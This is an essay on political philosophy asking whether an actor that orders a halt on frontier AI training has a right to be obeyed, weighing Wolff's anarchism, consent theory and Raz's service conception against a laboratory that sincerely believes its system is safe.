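# Consent and autonomy objections to a service-justified halt on AI development

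## What a right to order a halt would be

Political philosophers call a right to direct what other people do "authority". States claim this right over their residents, and philosophers have disagreed at least since Plato about where it could come from. The same disagreement bears on proposals to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people fear that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they want a government, a group of governments or even a single company to order a halt and enforce it. One defense of such an order is that everyone, including AI developers, already has reason to avoid a catastrophe and would be more likely to avoid it by obeying.

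Two older schools of thought deny that help of this kind gives anyone a right to be obeyed. Philosophical anarchists hold that states lack that right, though they need not want to abolish states. One of them, the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, argued in 1970 that an autonomous person may not defer to anyone's commands. Consent theorists hold that a person comes under another's authority only by agreeing to it.

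Suppose an actor can stop frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most advanced systems, anywhere in the world. It might control the supply of chips, or own a system good enough at hacking to shut down other people's data centers. The actor orders every laboratory to stop, and most do. The people who run one laboratory have tested their newest system carefully and at length. They sincerely believe it is safe, and they may be right. They want to finish training it. Do they have a duty to stop because the actor ordered it?

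### Power, advice, force and obedience

The actor has the power to make the dissenting laboratory stop, but that doesn't establish that the laboratory has a duty to stop. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, used the example of a thief who takes a wallet at gunpoint. The victim hands it over to avoid being shot, and nobody concludes that the thief had a right to the money. Most people see taxes differently, because they think someone who hides income cheats the government, while someone who hides money from a thief cheats nobody. If the actor had nothing but power, the dissenting laboratory would not be cheating it by moving a training run to a secret site.

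Legitimacy in the moral sense is an actual right to impose duties on people, to be obeyed and to enforce those duties, whatever people believe about it. The actor would therefore not gain a right to command just because all the other laboratories believed it had one. Social scientists often count a ruler as legitimate when the ruled accept the rule. A. John Simmons, one of the main living defenders of consent theory, objects in *Political Obligation and Authority* that a regime could then earn legitimacy by indoctrinating its subjects, or could owe it to their stupidity.

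The actor may also have good advice to give, because its staff may understand the risks of AI far better than the laboratory's staff do. Philosophers call this theoretical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe something, whereas practical authority gives people reasons to act. Experts need not claim a right to be obeyed or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority*, even a right to be believed. If the actor sends over its evidence, and the laboratory's scientists are persuaded by it and shut down the run, they have done what the actor wanted, but on Wolff's account they have not obeyed. They acted on an argument that could just as well have come from a friend or their own consciences.

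A liberty to coerce is a moral permission to use force. An actor with this permission does no wrong by cutting the power to the laboratory's data center, but the permission doesn't give the laboratory a duty to comply. Similarly, boxers in a ring may hit each other, but neither has a duty to stand still and be hit. So far as this permission goes, the laboratory may lock its doors, move its chips and continue its work.

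Some philosophers, including Robert Ladenson, think that political authority is only such a liberty. Simmons finds this implausible because states claim at least a right to exclude rivals, and a liberty alone excludes nobody. If one powerful actor had only a liberty to order a halt to AI training, a second could order the laboratories to start again, and the first would have no grounds for complaint. An intermediate view adds a duty not to interfere, but no duty to obey. A laboratory would then have to leave the actor's inspectors alone, but it would not have to stop training of its own accord. Simmons rejects this view too, arguing that states claim a right to their subjects' obedience, not merely a right to control them, as zookeepers might have a right to control animals.

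That argument concerns what states claim, and an actor who cared only about stopping the training runs could claim less. Ronald Dworkin thought that no general policy of enforcing law by force could be right unless the law created real obligations, but he allowed that a state may in special circumstances coerce people who have no duty to obey it. A halt to prevent extinction looks like a possible example. But if the actor relied on force alone, a laboratory that could dodge the force or afford the fine would do nothing wrong merely by ignoring the order. An English court rejected that view of fines in 1984, when it held that nobody can buy a right to disobey the law by paying the penalty. The difference matters in practice for companies as rich as the leading AI developers, because without a duty to obey, a fine is a price they can pay to continue rather than a punishment for a wrong.

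Only the right to be obeyed requires this duty, because it is a claim about what the laboratory must do. Power concerns the actor's means, advice concerns what the laboratory should believe, and a liberty to coerce concerns what the actor may do, so all three can exist while the laboratory remains morally free to ignore the order. Wolff wrote that obedience means doing what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it." This concerns the source of the duty more than the laboratory's motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state has no complaint against people who do as it directs from some other motive.

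### What it means for an order to bind whatever it says

A duty to obey is content-independent, meaning that it holds, within limits, whatever the order requires. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to keep to 55. If it had chosen 50, they would have had a duty to keep to 50. Similarly, an order to halt might forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, and laboratories would have had to respect a somewhat higher or lower limit if the actor had chosen one. Simmons contrasts this with the law against murder. People have a duty not to murder anyway, because murder is wrong, and that duty would not by itself show that they owe the law any obedience.

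An actor who claims a right to be obeyed claims that the dissenting laboratory must stop even if its system is safe. If the system is dangerous, the people who run it ought to stop whether or not anybody orders them to, and it is hard to tell what the order adds. If the system is safe, they have no duty to stop on grounds of danger, and any duty they do have probably comes from the order.

An order to halt would have to bind even laboratories that are right about their systems being safe, though this may seem harsh. If it bound only laboratories whose systems were truly dangerous, each laboratory would have to decide whether its own system was dangerous before it could know whether the order applied to it. This would undermine the actor's order, because a dissenting laboratory has already decided that its system is safe. Richard Friedman argued more generally in 1973 that if people can tell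 whether an utterance has authority only by judging its content, then authority is no different from advice.

The words "within limits" also matter. A manager can tell employees what their duties at work are, but has no authority to order them to do something dangerous or immoral. John Locke, the seventeenth-century founder of modern consent theory, held that even consent could not give a government power to destroy or enslave its subjects. So an actor with a right to order a halt need not have a right to order anything else. It could have the authority to order laboratories to stop training but not to demand that they hand over their models for its own use.

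### The service argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential account of how orders could bind people who never agreed to them. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects do what they already have reason to do. On this account, an order to halt AI development would be legitimate if it helped the people it bound do what they already had reason to do.

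1. Every laboratory already has a weighty reason not to help cause human extinction, whatever its own goals are.
2. A laboratory is likelier to act as that reason requires if it treats the order to halt as binding than if it relies on its own judgment about its own system.
3. On the question of whether to continue training, acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself, so a laboratory may let the actor's decision replace its own.
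4. When following someone's orders would help people in this way, and acting rightly matters more than deciding for themselves, those people have a duty to obey the orders, whether or not they have agreed to.
5. So every laboratory has a duty to obey the order to halt, including the one that sincerely believes its system is safe.

The comparison in premise 2 is what Raz called the normal justification thesis. It is a claim about likelihood, and it does not assume that the dissenting laboratory is mistaken. Raz said a person might do better by following someone else because of, for example, limited knowledge, bias or weak resolve. A company that has spent billions on a training run could have all three problems without being dishonest. Suppose twenty laboratories each sincerely judge their own systems safe, each has a 95 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The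 chance that at least one of them is wrong is then about 64 percent. If a single mistake could kill everyone, each laboratory has reason to distrust a level of confidence that would be adequate in other businesses.

The comparison also has to hold for each laboratory separately, because on Raz's account authority binds only the people who would do better by following it. A laboratory is not exempt just because it sincerely disagrees, but if it really were a better judge than the actor of when to stop, premise 2 would be false of it and the argument would give it no duty to obey. So a defender of the halt who wants to bind every laboratory has to show more than that laboratories do badly on average.

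Premise 3 is Raz's independence condition. People should make some choices for themselves even if they make them badly. Officials might pick better friends for someone than that person would, but it would still be better for the person to choose. Whether to risk everyone's lives does not look like that kind of choice, so most readers will probably accept premise 3 readily.

Wolff has to reject premise 3 on every subject, AI included. He holds that each person's primary obligation is to be autonomous, which means taking responsibility for one's actions by making the final decision about them oneself. Nobody may let another person's decision replace their own. Consent theorists can accept premise 3, since they think people may place themselves under authority by agreeing to it, but they reject premise 4. Simmons maintains that all persons have a right not to have others impose duties on them,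 and that they give up this right only by consenting. If an order would help the laboratory, then the laboratory has a good reason to accept the actor's authority, but this does not show that the actor already has that authority.

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still hold either objection. Wolff granted that people often have good reasons to comply even with an unjust government, for instance when defiance would do great harm, but he said these reasons don't settle whether the government has a right to command. A consent theorist could likewise urge the dissenting laboratory to stop at once. So even alarming new evidence about the risks of AI does not directly answer either objection. Such evidence strengthens premises 1 and 2 and may make premise 3 harder to deny, but it is much less clear that it supports premise 4.

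The conclusion also falls short of a full right to be obeyed. Wolff thought the duty to obey was owed to the person who gives the order, but Raz did not think it had to be. Replying to the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Raz distinguished the power to impose duties from a ruler's right that subjects fulfill them, and he meant his account to explain only the power. So even if the argument succeeds, the laboratory that trains in secret might do wrong without wronging the actor. The actor would need something further to claim that the laboratory owed it obedience.

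### Who would be subject to the halt

So far the actor could be anyone. But who orders the halt matters, because different people are subject to an order from a lone actor, a legislature or a group of states.

A halt imposed by a lone actor would be a pivotal act, a term in AI safety for one large action by a single actor meant to end the danger from uncontrolled AI development. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, has a looser definition that includes any event that decisively secures a win. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* uses the term only for the single act. People disagree about whether anyone should plan one. A lone actor has no citizens and no jurisdiction, so if the laboratories have a duty to obey it, that duty can hardly come from any office it holds and must rest entirely on the service argument. However, that argument would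 apply to every laboratory of which its premises are true, in any country.

A statute relies on a relationship that already exists, or that the state says exists. On September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a U.S. bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define the banned systems partly by capability, so a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks would count. A developer's belief that such a system was safe would therefore be no defense, so the ban would be content-independent in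 practice.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centers, but it would not order a halt on AI development, because a laboratory that already had enough chips could keep training models.

The ban on superintelligence would apply to every "person or entity," but a state does not ordinarily claim obedience from everybody. Simmons distinguishes the rights that states claim over their subjects, against outsiders and over territory. States expect their subjects to obey but expect outsiders only not to interfere. A laboratory in California would have to stop training under the American statute, whereas one in Shenzhen would at most have to refrain from undermining the halt in America. Sanders and Casar seem to accept this division, since for the rest of the world they propose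 international agreements, work with allies and export controls. An export control can deprive a foreign laboratory of chips, but it does not order that laboratory to do anything. If the United States shut down the Shenzhen laboratory by force, it would be acting toward that laboratory much as a lone actor would.

A halt by treaty is an agreement among states, each of which normally binds its own laboratories through its own law. This form of halt comes closest to resting on consent, because governments choose whether to join. But a laboratory that objects may never have agreed to anything, and a consent theorist will ask what gave its government the right to agree on its behalf. If a government refuses to join, not even the government has consented, and members that try to enforce the halt on laboratories in its territory are in the same position as the lone actor, though with more military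 force.

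## Wolff's argument of 1970 that an autonomous person cannot defer to authority

The campaign against nuclear weapons led Wolff, indirectly, to write *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), a short book that opens with a chapter on authority and autonomy. In 1960, when he was a young instructor at Harvard, he had an argument with a more eminent man that turned into a shouting match and then an anxiety attack. He retreated into political theory to keep his sanity. He expected to find a justification for the democratic state and told a class at Columbia University that he would present one, but halfway through the semester he had to admit that he had failed. By the time he published the book, he had concluded that a just state was a contradiction in terms, like a round square or a married bachelor.

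Wolff began his argument aware that whole populations might die, and he still concluded that nobody has a right to be obeyed.

### From responsibility to anarchism

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who can choose and reason have a duty to take responsibility for their actions.
2. Taking responsibility for an action means making the final decision about it oneself. Someone who does this is autonomous.
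3. Accepting another person's authority means doing what that person orders because they ordered it, which leaves the final decision to them.
4. So anyone who accepts authority fails in the duty to be autonomous.
5. That duty is a person's primary obligation, and nobody can have a duty to act against their primary obligation.
6. So nobody has a duty to obey a state, or anyone else, and no state is legitimate.

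Wolff does not state the second half of premise 5, but his argument needs it. If people could have both a duty to be autonomous and a weightier duty to obey, he would have shown only that the two duties conflict, not that there is no duty to obey.

The duty to take responsibility requires people to gather knowledge, examine their motives, predict outcomes and criticize the principles they act on. Wolff thought American citizens had to learn enough science to follow the debates about nuclear policy and reach their own conclusions, although he added that policy rarely turns on technical details. By this standard, a laboratory director who dismisses evidence of danger without examining it is not autonomous, even if the director feels independent. The director would still have no duty to obey an order to halt, but would be failing to take responsibility.

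Autonomous people can still learn from others what they ought to do. Wolff compared this to a mathematician accepting a colleague's result after following the proof, not to someone believing an explorer's account of places they cannot see. A laboratory may not take on trust the conclusion that it ought to stop training, but it may presumably trust the actor's test results, since Wolff was writing about moral obligations.

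People can forfeit their autonomy by obeying someone without asking whether the order is right, but they remain responsible for what they then do. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, connects this point with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's view that the most far-reaching effect of submitting to authority is losing one's sense of responsibility. The people who would enforce a halt could lose it too. If the actor orders an engineer to wreck a foreign data center with the night staff inside, the engineer will be responsible for the deaths, and it seems right that the engineer should think hard before obeying. This is probably the most attractive part of Wolff's position.

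Some defenders of majority rule say that it keeps the peace or promotes the general welfare, but Wolff called such points "strictly irrelevant" to whether a state has authority. He argued that someone who cooperates with the state for its good results, and would stop if they turned bad, still makes the final decision and so has not accepted the state's authority. Someone who gives up that decision loses their autonomy, even if the results are good. The service argument for a halt also derives a duty to obey from good results, so the same dilemma applies to it.

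Wolff came closest to the service argument when he discussed the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In one of Wolff's examples, a hospital intern mistakes appendicitis for poisoning and orders a stomach pump, which would be fatal. A senior doctor cancels the order and so helps the intern achieve the goal of curing the patient. Rousseau thought that a majority does much the same for the people it outvotes. Wolff objected that majorities are often wrong about the general good. A defender of the halt might answer this objection about reliability with evidence that the actor judges better than the laboratories do. But the example supports preventing a mistake more clearly than it supports a duty to obey, because the intern's order was to a nurse, and once the senior doctor had canceled it, the patient was safe whether or not the intern deferred to anyone.

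### The one authority Wolff accepted

Wolff thought one kind of state, a unanimous direct democracy, could escape his argument. Every member votes on every law, and a single vote against a proposal defeats it. Each member has therefore willed every law, and people who follow the laws are following their own decisions. Wolff insisted that this is real authority, since the community may use its combined power against a member who votes for a law and later resists it. He thought some nineteenth-century utopian communities and Israeli kibbutzim had worked more or less like this for a time. The arrangement collapses once members disagree about anything important.

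There are few enough frontier laboratories that they could try something similar. If all twenty voted for a limit on training runs, then on Wolff's view each would have a duty to respect the limit and would remain autonomous. But the dissenting laboratory would have voted no, which would have blocked the halt. A treaty would not solve the problem either. Wolff wrote that when representatives vote without specific instructions from the people they represent, even a unanimous parliament can bind only its own deputies. By the same reasoning, a treaty that every government signed would bind the governments but not the laboratories.

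Wolff treats two kinds of unanimous agreement differently, and it is hard to see why. In the first, a community unanimously adopts principles for arbitrating economic disputes. A member who then loses a case must accept the ruling, but Wolff says this member remains autonomous because the principles came from the member's own will. In the second, a community unanimously agrees to follow the majority, and he calls the result "voluntary slavery." In both cases, people agree in advance to accept decisions they have not seen. Perhaps his best defense is that arbitrators only apply principles the members have already examined, whereas a majority can make new ones. On that reading, the laboratories could remain autonomous if they unanimously appointed inspectors to check training runs against a fixed limit, but they would give up their autonomy if they appointed a regulator with the power to lower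 the limit.

### The sinking ship and the dissenting laboratory

An autonomous person need not ignore orders. Wolff imagined himself on a sinking ship where the captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats and everyone else is obeying because he is the captain. A passenger may decide to do what the captain says, since disobedience would cause confusion and the confusion would be generally harmful. Wolff denied that this passenger is obeying the captain. The passenger would make the same decision, for the same reasons, if someone with no rank at all had started issuing "orders" and people had happened to follow them. (Michael Huemer later used a lifeboat to ask a different question, about when an emergency permits force.)

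A laboratory could treat an order to halt in the same way. Suppose nineteen of the twenty have stopped. If the last one carries on openly, the others may start again to avoid falling behind, and one of the less careful ones may cause the disaster. The people who run the last laboratory could stop for this reason even though they think their own system is safe. They would have the same reason if the other nineteen had stopped because of a trade association or a false rumor. Like a laboratory that stops because the evidence persuades it, they would not be acknowledging the actor's authority.

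On the ship, however, everyone can see who is disobeying, whereas a laboratory that trains in secret might cause no confusion. If its people are convinced that the system is safe and that the other laboratories won't find out, the passenger's reason for complying does not apply to them, and in Wolff's view the order itself gives them no other reason. He could call them reckless if they had overlooked something, but he could not say that they did wrong by disobeying.

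Higher stakes don't change this, but they greatly affect what the laboratory should decide. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit of finishing the training. On a simple comparison of expected results, the laboratory should continue only if *p* is smaller than *B*/*L*. When the possible loss is a hundred times the benefit, a chance of danger above 1 percent is too high. When it is a million times the benefit, the laboratory should stop unless the chance is below one in a million. A laboratory that is 95 percent sure that its system is safe would then be reckless to continue. Wolff noted that philosophers had not agreed on whether people should maximize expected value, but a more cautious rule would make continuing even harder to justify.

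The order may affect the numbers in this comparison, but it is not itself one of the things compared. It may be evidence that *p* is higher than the laboratory thought, or other laboratories' obedience may change what would happen if this one continued. The people who run the laboratory still make the comparison, so they still make the final decision. Wolff's premise is that nobody may hand that decision over, and he makes no exception based on the number of lives in danger.

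Wolff also thought that a society of anarchists could defend itself with volunteers, and that if too few people volunteered, it would be wrong to command the rest to fight. He asked why a nation should continue to exist if its people do not wish to defend it. That question has much less force against a halt, because a laboratory that continued and turned out to be wrong would kill billions of people who had wanted someone to defend them. These people may well have a right to be protected, perhaps by force, but that would not by itself give the actor imposing the halt a right to be obeyed.

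### Promises and doctors

If it is wrong to let someone else decide what one does, promising looks wrong too. A person who has promised to help a friend move on Saturday must turn up even if another plan seems better by then, and the friend can insist on it. Ward, in *Never Trust a Wolff?*, finds this objection in Simmons, who asked why a promise to obey the state should threaten autonomy more than other promises do. The eighteenth-century anarchist William Godwin accepted the conclusion and rejected promising. Wolff could hardly do the same, because a later book of his, which Ward quotes, derives moral obligations from commitments that rational people freely make to each other, or would make if they tried to reach an agreement.

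Ward defends Wolff with an idea from Reiman, one of Wolff's earliest critics. According to Ward, Reiman's book-length reply to Wolff, *In Defense of Political Philosophy* (1972), accepts that nobody can be bound by a "wild-card" promise, a promise to do whatever somebody else later specifies. Such a promise would commit people to an act whether it was right or wrong. Reiman still thought that states could be legitimate, because people are better off with a system of laws than without one, but Wolff had already dismissed arguments of that kind as irrelevant. Ward argues that a promise to a friend has limits that both people understand, whereas a state can keep changing its laws after people have promised to obey it.

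Two critics, Beauchamp and Witkowski, had anticipated part of this in *A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (1973). Ward reports their point that few defenders of the state think a promise to obey it is unlimited, and answers that the state can move the limits after people have promised.

This may save ordinary promises, but it differs slightly from Wolff's view. Ward holds that a promise to obey the state is void from the start. Wolff wrote that the promise creates an obligation, and even that any state founded on such a promise is legitimate, but that people who make it give up their autonomy.

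Ward's defense also does little to help the dissenting laboratory. The laboratory knows exactly what an order to stop training requires, and pausing a training run is about as harmless as anything an authority could demand. If obedience is objectionable only because the authority might later order something terrible, a duty to obey this one order seems no worse than a promise to help a friend move. Wolff's original complaint, that someone else makes the final decision, does apply to the order to halt, but it also applies to the promise.

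Wolff's obvious reply is that people who promise make their final decision when they promise, and that the dissenting laboratory has made no such decision. This is a good answer, but it would require Wolff to give up the claim that nobody may defer to authority and keep only the consent theorists' weaker claim that nobody has to defer without having agreed to.

Trusting doctors raises a similar problem for Wolff. He granted that patients who commit themselves to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes give up their autonomy about their health, and that this can be reasonable. He even wondered whether it is ever reasonable not to do so in a world of technical expertise. A defender of the halt will ask why a laboratory should not likewise give up its autonomy on the single question of when to stop training, where outsiders may judge better and a mistake could kill everyone. Wolff could reply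 that the patient chose the doctor and can leave, whereas the laboratory never chose the actor imposing the halt, but this reply again relies on consent. He could also say that even a reasonable decision to trust the doctor does not show that the doctor had a right to obedience beforehand. This second reply seems right, and it doesn't depend on the claim that deferring is always wrong.

### Whether autonomy outranks every other duty

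In a preface to the 1998 edition, Wolff called the obligation to be autonomous "overriding," but he never argued that it outranks every other. In the original preface, he admitted that he had "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory." According to Ward's summary, several early critics, including Beauchamp and Witkowski, thought Wolff cared about autonomy at the expense of other virtues. More recently, *Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism* treats respect for autonomy as one demand that can conflict with others, such as justice. It denies that justice will always win, and on such a view autonomy does not always win either.

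Suppose a director could reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point by promising to stop training whenever the actor said so, and could not reduce it in any other way. With about eight billion people alive, the promise would save 80 million lives on average. It is very hard to believe that the director ought to refuse in order to keep the final decision. If the director may make the promise, autonomy does not override everything else, and premise 5 is false. Wolff would then not have shown that the laboratory has no duty to obey, though this would not prove that it has one.

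The best defense of Wolff is that autonomy is the activity of weighing considerations rather than one of them. A director who considers the 80 million lives and decides to make the promise has decided autonomously, so the duty to be autonomous cannot have been a reason against the promise. This makes the ranking far more plausible, but it makes the conflict with authority less obvious, because someone might decide in the same way, on good grounds, to follow a person who judges better. In 1998 Wolff allowed that one could treat autonomy as a matter of degree and look for the least bad compromise. A halt that took one decision away from a laboratory and left it all the others would then be a fairly small loss of autonomy.

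Vallicella's *Notes on Anarchism III* lists three ways to deal with Wolff's conflict: deny that the state has authority, deny that people have a duty to be autonomous, or deny that the two contradict each other. Wolff denied the authority. Critics who think he overrated autonomy at least weaken the duty. Raz denied the contradiction, arguing that deferring to someone can itself be an exercise of judgment. According to Gur, Raz did not dispute the moral status Wolff gave autonomy.

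### A priori and a posteriori anarchism

Wolff's anarchism is a priori, meaning that he reached it by reasoning about what authority and autonomy are, without examining the record of any particular state. A posteriori anarchists think a legitimate state is possible, but they have looked at the arguments for a duty to obey existing states and found them unconvincing. Simmons, the best-known of them, bases his anarchism on the lack of real consent. In *El anarquismo filosófico*, the Spanish version of his essay on the subject, he calls the division between a priori and a posteriori anarchism perhaps the most basic one among anarchist theories.

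The a priori version is stronger and easier to refute, because a single possible state with real authority would be a counterexample. Ward lists the philosopher Harry Frankfurt among the critics who found Wolff inconsistent in calling the just state logically impossible. Wolff left himself open to this charge by describing a unanimous direct democracy that would have authority, accepting that a state founded on promises would be legitimate, and still hoping at the end of the book that rational people of good will could create a form of association that left everyone autonomous. A more careful version of his conclusion would be that no state has authority over people who disagree with its orders and have not given up their autonomy. That claim is still strong, and it still applies to the dissenting laboratory.

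A priori and a posteriori anarchists would also respond differently to an order to halt. Wolff could deny the order's authority without knowing who gave it, how great the danger is or whether the halt would work. An a posteriori anarchist has to examine the case, because the actor might have a justification that ordinary governments lack, and new evidence or a new agreement among the laboratories could in principle make the order binding. Gur classes Raz as a moderate a posteriori anarchist because Raz doubted that people have a general duty to obey the law.

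## Raz's first reply, 1975 to 1986: deferring can be an exercise of judgement

Raz thought Wolff had overlooked a kind of reason. Most reasons count for or against doing something, and people usually decide by weighing them against each other. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argued that people can also have reasons not to act on certain other reasons, and he called these exclusionary reasons. If he was right, a person can follow an order without weighing its merits and still do what they themselves think they have most reason to do.

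### Reasons not to act on other reasons

One of Raz's examples involves no authority. A woman called Ann hears late one evening about an investment and has until midnight to accept it. She turns it down because she is too tired and upset after a long day to trust her own judgment, not because she thinks the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on whatever she would conclude about the investment that night, though it doesn't make the investment any worse. A director who has to decide whether to continue a training run that cost billions may be in a similar state. Pressure from investors gives the director a reason to distrust the conclusion that the system is safe, even though the pressure doesn't make the system more dangerous.

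According to Raz, a binding order gives people a reason to do what it requires and a reason not to act on at least some of the reasons against doing it. Fives (2023), in *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, compares giving to charity with paying taxes that help the poor. People decide whether to give by weighing the good their money would do against the cost to them. If a tax law is binding, they have to pay even when they know the government spends the money inefficiently, because the law excludes that objection from their decision rather than outweighing it.

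Raz thought people could reflect on an order as much as they liked, provided they did not act on the reasons it excluded. An order also excludes only reasons against doing as it requires, so a laboratory ordered to halt may still do so because it fears its own system. Fives stresses that an order need not be conclusive, because Raz accepted that some reasons against obeying can still defeat it. An order to halt would exclude the laboratory's reasons for thinking its system safe, because the actor had to assess those reasons. It might not exclude the risk that cutting the power at once would start a fire. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore recalls three formal debates with Raz about exclusionary reasons in the 1980s and finds that the idea hardly changed after 1975.

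### Which of Wolff's steps Raz rejects

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz applied this idea to Wolff. He started from a principle Wolff could have accepted, that everyone has both a right and a duty to follow their own judgment about what to do, all things considered, and that it is never reasonable to give this up. But exclusionary reasons are among the things to consider. A director might conclude that the actor is the better judge of danger, and that its order is therefore a good reason to set aside the laboratory's own findings. If the director then stops the run, they are acting on their own judgment of all the reasons, and they would violate the principle if they carried on.

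Raz could therefore accept most of what Wolff assumed.

| Wolff's step | Raz's position |
|---|---|
| 1. People who can choose and reason have a duty to take responsibility for their actions. | Accepts |
| 2. Taking responsibility means making the final decision oneself. | Accepts, if this is the decision about what to do all things considered |
| 3. Accepting authority means doing what someone orders because they ordered it, which leaves the final decision to them. | Accepts the first half and rejects the second |
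| 4. Anyone who accepts authority fails in the duty to be autonomous. | Rejects |
| 5. That duty is a person's primary obligation, and nobody can have a duty to act against it. | Has no need to reject it |
| 6. Nobody has a duty to obey, and no state is legitimate. | Rejects, but agrees that people have no general obligation to obey the law |

The dispute is about step 3. A "final decision" can be a decision about the merits, which here means whether the system is safe. It can also be a decision about what to do after considering everything, including who is more likely to be right about the merits. People who obey let someone else decide the merits, but they can still decide what to do. Raz wrote in 1995 that anarchists assume without argument that autonomous people must decide every issue on its merits.

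Wolff could not dismiss Raz's director as he dismissed the passenger on the sinking ship. The passenger does what the captain says only to avoid confusion, so Wolff could fairly deny that this is obedience. But Raz's director obeys in Wolff's own sense, because they stop because the actor ordered it and don't work out whether stopping is best.

The reply works less well for the dissenting laboratory. Its people don't think the actor is a better judge than they are, so obeying would mean acting against their own judgment. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, asks whether, on Raz's theory, an authority can be legitimate over people who don't believe it is. If it can't, sincere doubts about the actor free the laboratory from any duty to stop. If it can, the laboratory may have a duty to stop, but Raz can't claim that the laboratory would be relying on its own judgment in doing so. Kirby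 finds support for both answers in Raz's work and thinks Raz had to choose between them.

A defender of the halt could take a middle position, that the laboratory must obey if a reasonable inquiry would show that the actor judges better. A director could not then avoid the duty by refusing to look at the actor's record. But a director who looked carefully and still disagreed would have to obey against their own judgment, and Raz's reply to Wolff does not cover that case.

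### Whether one part of autonomy gives way to another

Gur argues that Raz's reply, even if it succeeds, leaves some of the conflict between authority and autonomy in place, because one aspect of a person's autonomy still gives way to another. In the laboratory's case, the director would presumably keep the decision about whom to trust but give up acting on their own conclusion about whether the system is safe.

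Raz's defenders can answer by separating two things he called autonomy. As Kirby points out, Raz described his 1979 principle as a principle of rationality, and he thought nobody could ever have reason to abandon it. Elsewhere he usually meant the value of shaping one's own life through one's projects, commitments and relationships. He accepted that other reasons can outweigh this value, and his independence condition protects the choices where they do not. A director who stops because they trust the actor's judgment respects the principle of rationality completely. They may lose some control over their life's work, but Wolff's argument was about responsibility for one's actions, not control over one's career.

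This answers the charge of contradiction, though Gur still seems right that the director gives something up. Wolff's responsible person gathers evidence and understands why an action is right, whereas a director who defers may understand only why the actor deserves trust. If an employee asked why the run had to stop, the director could point to the actor's record but might be unable to explain the danger. That loss is real, but it is not the contradiction Wolff needed, because a director could sensibly accept it to reduce the risk of killing everyone.

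However, Kirby notes that Raz never justified the 1979 principle and apparently never restated it in his later accounts of authority. This is a weak point in the defense, because a critic who thinks autonomy requires more than rationality will want to know why the principle captures the part of autonomy that matters.

### Three theses about authority

So far Raz had shown at most that people can obey without ceasing to be autonomous. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) uses three theses to explain when they ought to obey.

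The dependence thesis is that authorities should base their orders on reasons that already apply to the people they are ordering. Craig (2009), in *Raz and His Critics*, sums up Raz's theory as the view that authorities mediate between people's reasons and their actions. A company that ordered a halt to protect its own lead would breach the dependence thesis, even if the halt happened to make everyone safer.

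People's reasons can differ from their interests. Raz believed that whether someone has a reason to do something generally doesn't depend on what that person believes, and many of people's reasons concern the good of others. Every laboratory has a reason not to kill strangers, so a halt can "serve" a laboratory in Raz's sense even if it bankrupts the laboratory.

The normal justification thesis is the test in premise 2 of the service argument. It compares results over a range of cases, so someone can pass it and still give some bad orders.

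The pre-emption thesis holds that a binding order replaces the reasons the authority had to weigh. Raz derived it from the dependence thesis. If the actor orders a halt because AI is dangerous, a laboratory that treats both the order and the danger as reasons to stop counts the danger twice. It avoids this by letting the order replace its own assessment of the danger.

Some critics think the double counting shows a flaw in authority itself. According to Fives, the political philosopher George Klosko accepts that people often ought to obey the law but denies that they should ever defer to it. On Klosko's view, the reason not to steal is that stealing is wrong, and its illegality adds no further moral reason. Fives replies that this doesn't explain speed limits, since only the law gives drivers a reason to keep to one exact speed. The same is true of a limit on computation, because thinking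 about danger would not lead every laboratory to the same number.

### One hundred training runs

An invented example shows why Raz thought people should let orders replace their own assessments. A developer and an authority each classify the same 100 training runs as safe or unsafe. The developer alone gets 80 right, and the authority gets 95. If the developer always follows the authority, it gets 95 right. If it overrides the authority whenever they disagree, its answers are the same as if it had judged alone, so it gets 80.

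The developer will sometimes be right when the authority is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about roughly 23 runs. The authority will be right about 19 of these and the developer about four. The developer would do best to override the authority in only those four, but it thinks it is right in all 23.

Raz considered and rejected a compromise in which a person treats the authority's reasons as, for example, 20 percent stronger than they seem and then decides. When the developer defers, it does as well as the authority, but when it still overrides the authority, it is wrong at the same rate as before. If it now overrides the authority in only ten of the 23 cases, and its confidence doesn't help it choose which ten, it will on average get about 88 runs right, better than 80 but worse than 95. Overriding helps only if the developer can pick out cases in which it is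 right more than half the time.

Unlike the authority in this example, a halt doesn't sort safe runs from unsafe ones. If ten of the 100 runs are dangerous, a halt that stops all of them is right only ten times. But some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the developer's 20 mistakes consist of letting two dangerous runs continue and stopping 18 safe ones. Compared with leaving the decisions to the developer, the halt prevents two disasters and stops 72 more safe systems. The halt is worth it if one disaster is worse than losing 36 safe systems, as it surely is if the disaster is human extinction. A defender of the halt might therefore meet Raz's test without showing that the actor is good at judging individual systems. It could be enough to show that some systems are dangerous and that laboratories would miss some of them.

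### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

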